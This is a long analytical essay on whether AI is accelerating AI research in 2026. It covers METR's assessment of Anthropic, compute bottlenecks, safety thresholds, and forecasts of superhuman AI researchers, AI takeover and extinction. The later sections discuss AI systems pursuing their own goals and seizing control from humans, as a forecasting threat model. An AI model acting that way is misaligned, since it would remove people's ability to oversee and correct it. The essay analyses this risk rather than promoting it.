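The main objection to rapid self-improvement is that research labour cannot replace the computing power that experiments need. Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model that gives labour (*L*) and computing power (*C*) equal weight,

research output = (½*L*ᵖ + ½*C*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(*L* × *C*). The table shows how output changes if a company multiplies its research labour but keeps the same chips.

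| How well labour replaces computing power | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Badly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

In the first row, even a company with a million AI scientists could never do more than twice as much research. Self-improvement is much harder than it looked even in the second row, where doubling the workforce raises output only by a factor of √2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − ½) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *r* exceeds 2. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling would take 26 per cent longer than the one before.

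*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* studies four AI companies using two models that give opposite results, so it does not settle which row is right. In the main model, which counts all the computing power a company has for research, labour can easily replace computing power. In the other, which counts how many experiments that computing power could run at close to the size of the largest models at the time, labour can hardly replace those experiments. The largest models have grown so fast that a company with far more chips than it had in 2019 may be able to run no more of these experiments than it could then.

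The choice between the models depends on how much researchers can learn about large systems from small experiments. The speedrun algorithm Muon worked in a leading AI model, which suggests that results from small experiments can carry over. But small experiments could miss a method whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's does.

A good reply to the objection is that when a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments then grow together, and progress again speeds up whenever *r* is above 1. A better researcher also needs fewer experiments. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to find about 20 that helped, so an AI that could recognise half the failures in advance would save nearly half the computing. The reply is weaker if every important idea must be tested at full size, because companies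 use efficiency gains to build bigger models.

### Anthropic's measurements up to September 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much their own models speed up their research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support it.

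Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

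A more relevant objection from METR was that Anthropic, by asking whether AI could fully automate research, had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account changes Anthropic planned to make, kept this criticism.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat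 lower.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments in real work when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Its staff showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Improving on a known mistake is easier than choosing well in general, so the models' judgement was improving but probably still worse than the researchers'.

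The slow parts of a job limit how much speeding up the rest can help, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90 per cent of a job ten times faster and the other 10 per cent no faster, the whole job takes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the original time, so it is only about five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. It has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

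In a risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. Reporting this as "less than 2" was accurate, but it misled readers about how close the company was to 2.

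Anthropic had made the factor of 2 a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has also given lower estimates in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

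### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did its own assessment between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, staff numbers, computing power and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data.

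The main public measurement of whether AI progress has sped up uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each Anthropic model's score against its date and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR based its overall conclusion partly on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

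METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but that they do not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, because the scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

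Staff gave far higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people had answered with little thought, and that a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

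Outsiders cannot check most of the report, which is its biggest weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

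Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also leave the company in control of which evidence the public sees. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

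### How solid is the doubling?

METR repeated its analysis of the test scores with different statistical methods, tests and models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, although Rodriguez reports that almost all were around 2.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested another way to read the scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4. A commenter on the forum LessWrong similarly finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the chart quite well (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

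The commenter gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. If the acceleration without the jump was 1.4, the rise would have been about 21 points, and the jump would have to account for the other 8. That is about half a year's progress at the old rate, which a much larger model could plausibly produce. METR found that training compute grew no faster than before, but that does not rule out such a jump, because a company can put a larger share of its computing into one model while the total grows steadily.

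The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. This is true, but it cannot persuade anyone who does not already trust METR.

METR also gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, which is easier than leading. Another is that its rivals trained their models more closely for the tests, so Anthropic's scores understated its progress by comparison. The public record shows even less acceleration. The best Epoch score from any company rose by about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, almost the same as the earlier rate.

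METR's chart also includes unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October. If leading companies have started to wait longer before releasing their best models, a chart of public models would miss some of the recent progress. But the LessWrong commenter suspects that some of the unreleased models are versions of ones already released, which would mean the chart has fewer independent data points than it seems to. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says he ended up convinced.

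The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it does little to answer Naam's objection that such tests overstate what AI can do in real work. METR accepts that the index may exaggerate the acceleration for this reason, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR thinks the index may also understate the acceleration, because it has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on the world. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI has begun to solve famous problems although its test scores have not started rising much faster.

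The scores and METR's judgement of the hidden data are both evidence that AI is making a real difference to AI research. They count much less against a sceptic who accepts an acceleration of 1.3 or 1.4 but doubts that it extends to open-ended research.

### How much faster do the researchers work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

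Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, which grows through better methods and more training compute. If each normally supplies half the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double total growth from 1 to 2, because they have to supply 1.5 instead of 0.5. If methods normally supply two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

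Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and replace each other moderately well, as in the σ = 1 row of the table above. Under these assumptions, research output grows with the square root of labour, so AI has to multiply research labour by 4 to 9 (2² to 3²) for methods to improve two to three times as fast.

Finally, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so a company that moves through them twice as fast needs ever more labour to keep up that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, each researcher would need to do about ten days' work in a day, though she stresses that the figure could be much higher or lower. Employing ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, because they would get in one another's way.

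Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. But the match depends on how much progress has sped up. If Ord is right that progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and AI causes 80 per cent of the extra 0.4, then AI alone makes progress 1.32 times as fast. If methods normally supply half the growth, they must improve 1.64 times as fast to account for this, which takes only about 2.7 times as much labour. The staff's estimates would then be far too high, as we would expect from METR's earlier research.

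Amdahl's law also implies that research as a whole can go ten times faster only if the part that AI does not speed up is at most 10 per cent of the work. Anthropic says that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the total, so a tenfold gain is possible but leaves little room for slow meetings, code review or waiting for training runs to finish.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

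Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress is a reason for stronger precautions. According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. In its stock market flotation documents, the company first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based on the current pace and its expectations for its next models.

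OpenAI rates individual models instead. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section on self-improvement. OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the level below "Critical", as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model with this rating that the company has released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach "High".

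The rating describes what a model can do, not how fast OpenAI's research is moving. The company's task data better show how far automation has gone. In October, its agents working unaided still failed at nearly two thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks. OpenAI hopes to have an AI that can make progress in deep learning research by March 2028.

### Would the speed-up feed itself?

Even a well-established doubling would not show whether *r* is above 1, because total research effort rises steeply while AI is taking over work from people, whatever the value of *r*. Once AI does nearly all the research, further acceleration depends on whether each gain in efficiency adds enough research effort to produce the next one faster.

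Anthropic had not reached that point in the autumn of 2026. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research end to end under human supervision, up from almost none at the start of the year.

METR's search for bottlenecks is more relevant to *r*. It looked for limits on new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no sign that any would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If experiments were about to become a severe constraint, internal company data would be the most likely place to see it. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it says it is not confident in the result. Anthropic also redacted this part of the analysis.

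People may remain a bottleneck if models cannot learn to choose good research directions. Anthropic thinks this would slow the loop but not stop it. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This fits the day-to-day work of an AI company, but it fits less well with the finding by Gundlach's team that the transformer and the 2022 correction to scaling produced most of the measured gain in efficiency. A company could automate all the routine work and still have to wait for the next major idea.

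Anthropic itself acknowledges that the trend might stall because judgement does not improve with more training, and that overcoming this might require a new design to replace the transformer. It considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far. If the trend did stall this way, rapid self-improvement would again depend on one missing piece.

The gains could be very large even if *r* is below 1. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every eight months, *r* is 0.7, and AI suddenly multiplies research labour by 100. If labour were all that mattered, the next doubling would take about two and a half days. Each later doubling would take 1.35 times as long as the one before, but the first 15 would happen within 20 months and make software more than 30,000 times as efficient. The technology might reach physical limits before then.

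The need for experiments shrinks this burst. If labour and a fixed amount of computing power matter equally, 100 times the labour gives only ten times the research output. The first doubling of efficiency then takes about 24 days, and each one takes nearly twice as long as the last. The first four doublings take 11 months instead of the 32 they would have taken before, but the fifth is slower than the old pace. This 16-fold gain would still be a big event. On the brain-based estimate used earlier, it would raise the number of human-level copies that one training run's hardware could support from 58,000 to about 930,000.

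Companies will also keep adding chips, so progress would probably be faster than in this second case. Repeating METR's measurement could help show by how much. If AI had multiplied research labour several times more by autumn 2027 but progress was still only twice as fast as before, falling returns or a shortage of experiments would be offsetting most of the extra effort.

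## What odds do forecasters give?

METR's November report led several well-known forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, but they are forecasting different events. Some forecasts are about AI that can automate AI research. Others are about AI that can do all intellectual work, which requires many skills that AI research does not. Still others are about humans losing control, which also depends on how people respond and what the AI systems try to do.

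In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcast host Prakash Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He thinks no single AI can take control of the future, because AI has many competing owners and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November covers two milestones, the superhuman AI researcher and "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which Lifland and colleagues define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Paul Christiano gave his estimates in three lectures, which *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces, and in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. Later in the month, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought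 together Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress.

Older forecasts come from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and also asked superforecasters. The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports an estimate of the chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

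| Forecaster | Date | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI that automates AI research** | | | | |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | As above | Median 2027 (before: about 2030) |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | None stated | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
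| **AI that can do all intellectual work** | | | | |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Presumably no slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | None stated | Over 50% before 2029 |
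| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo | None stated | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | None stated | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None stated | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
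| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| **Loss of control or extinction** | | | | |
| Christiano | Sept 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | None reported | 15% within three years |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Hinton | Dec 2024 | AI causes human extinction | None reported | 10–20% within 30 years |

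### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
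|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

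The last method uses the group's main model, which simulates AI progress under many assumptions. The group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in those. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the superhuman researcher arrived later.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most use measurements from the same company over the same few months. If Toby Ord is right that progress at Anthropic is only 1.4 times as fast, several of the dates would move later together.

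The new evidence also cast doubt on the model. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the fastest in the group, the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November. Discarding simulations cannot correct a mistake that they all share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10 per cent chance that the model was badly wrong, and that the chance of such a speed-up was 30 per cent if it was and 4 per cent if it wasn't. Seeing the speed-up would then raise the chance that the model is badly wrong to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.036), or about 45 per cent. The group looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions.

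Some evidence that appeared after the update points the other way. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI released research on 18 November that used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress. OpenAI's staff still found AI very useful, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Forecasters who extend Anthropic's acceleration to the whole industry have to explain why OpenAI's was so much smaller.

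### Christiano's six to twelve months

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the United States military. In his first lecture, he said there was a high risk of this within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him giving the period for a meaningful risk as six to eighteen months in the second lecture.

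These are periods in which he thinks the risk is too large to accept. They are not his best guess of when a takeover will happen, and he said much of the risk comes later. In the interview, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. If developers proceeded at full speed, he thought it would be significantly more than 10 per cent.

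His numbers are consistent. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, followed by even odds on who ends up in control, gives about 17 per cent. The change from September is also smaller than it sounds. A 15 per cent risk over three years, spread evenly, is about 5 per cent a year, so his estimate for the coming year may have roughly doubled.

Christiano was responding to METR's report and to AI's recent success in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit, he claimed that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. He accepts that such research is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are also putting much more money into automating it. He told his audience that he had no quantitative model of takeover and no comparable past events,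 so any number was a subjective opinion.

Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious about the dates. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, assuming no one slows down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks much of the sudden alarm was overdue, because METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying about themselves for months.

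### Why the numbers differ

Small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks but only by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

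The Metaculus question on the first general AI system includes a robotics test in which the system must assemble a complicated model car. An AI could take over all of Anthropic's research without passing that test. Metaculus forecasters predicted August 2028 for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI".

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The institute defined AGI strictly, so an AI that could do every office job but one would not count.

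Forecasters can also agree more than their median years suggest. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives the same event more than 50 per cent. Patel reports that both consider this a fairly small difference and think either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

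Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to trust trends. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic were self-reinforcing, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. Naam distrusts trends in benchmark results, so he looks at the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. He used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so growth could be slow at OpenAI but fast at Anthropic.

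The surveys and the Metaculus forecast in the table are also older than METR's report. Some of those forecasters would probably give earlier dates now, but nobody can tell how much earlier without asking them again.

### Two routes to the same year

People who disagree about whether AI lacks an essential piece can still expect superintelligence at about the same time. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he still thinks current models lack basic learning abilities. But he expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Both views can be right if human or AI researchers develop the missing abilities by then.

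Suppose one forecaster thinks existing methods will be enough once AI has gained another 60 points on a capability index. At 15 points a year, that takes four years. A second forecaster thinks AI needs a new idea, gives researchers a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, and expects scaling it up to take one more year. The chance of finding the idea passes 50 per cent after about three years, so this forecaster's median is also about four years away. The Lindy calculation would suggest a much slower search for an advance as big as the transformer, but someone who expects AI to help with the search might believe the 20 per cent figure.

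If the index began to rise by 30 points a year, the first forecaster would expect superintelligence in two years, but the second might hardly change their date unless the improvement also made the missing idea easier to find. The second forecaster also has to allow for much longer waits, because a 20 per cent yearly chance of finding the idea leaves an 11 per cent chance that nobody finds it within ten years.

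### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have often underestimated AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts did only a little better, at 8.6 per cent. The institute now says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

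One wrong assumption can spoil an otherwise good forecast. A review quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that two influential forecasts, by Cotra and by the researcher Tom Davidson, were fairly accurate about company spending and the price of computing. But they expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by 30 per cent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

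Forecasters who follow AI closely also underestimated AI progress in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Christiano says his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress.

Other forecasts were too fast. When the *AI 2027* team graded its scenario, it found that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A critic quoted in a discussion on Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The team estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. Someone pointed out in reply that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. The scenario was also faster than the team itself had expected. Scott Alexander,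 who helped to write it, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and that others on the team had later ones.

Anthropic made an even bolder prediction, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. In a post, Redwood Research spelled out what this would mean in practice and put the chance of it at about 6 per cent. The deadline is very close, and people still direct most of Anthropic's research, by the company's own measurements.

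The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Lifland's median forecast for TED-AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by the end of that year. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. An important reason was that the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's report later suggested that lowering it was a mistake.

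By April 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates were only slightly earlier, and that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. A reader pointed out on the project's blog that Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25 to 23 per cent. Less than three months later, everyone in the group put that chance between 35 and 65 per cent.

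Large revisions can be reasonable. Raising a probability from 23 to 50 per cent requires evidence that is about 3.3 times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. An unexpected doubling of the pace of AI progress might well provide evidence that strong. But equally strong opposing evidence would bring the estimate back to 23 per cent, so a few months of disappointing results could undo most of the November change.

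### Odds of takeover and extinction

Forecasters disagree far more about how likely the worst outcomes are than about when powerful AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. Shapira has interviewed an economist who puts the chance of doom at 0.1 per cent. Hinton puts it at 10 per cent or more, over a shorter period than the tournament covered.

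The word "doom" may cover different events. Narayanan, who puts the chance of doom at zero, also sees a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon. Many people would call that the end of humanity. Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that some people use such phrases to mean everyone dies, and others to mean humans gradually lose influence.

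Survey answers have the same problem. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked other researchers how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

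There is little reason to trust the precision of these numbers, given how people arrive at them. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, and success at predicting test scores is little evidence that someone can judge how governments would respond to a hostile AI. Someone who gives a number in a lecture or podcast may also have spent much less time on it than on the argument around it.

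Forecasters who agree may not have reached their views independently. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Their agreement may reflect years of discussing the same evidence. People who think the danger is high are also more likely to spend their careers on it, so a survey of safety researchers will tend to find high estimates even if the arguments for them are weak.

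The tournament's organisers paid participants to exchange arguments over several months and offered prizes for persuasive explanations. The superforecasters and the AI experts still ended with very different estimates of the probability of extinction.
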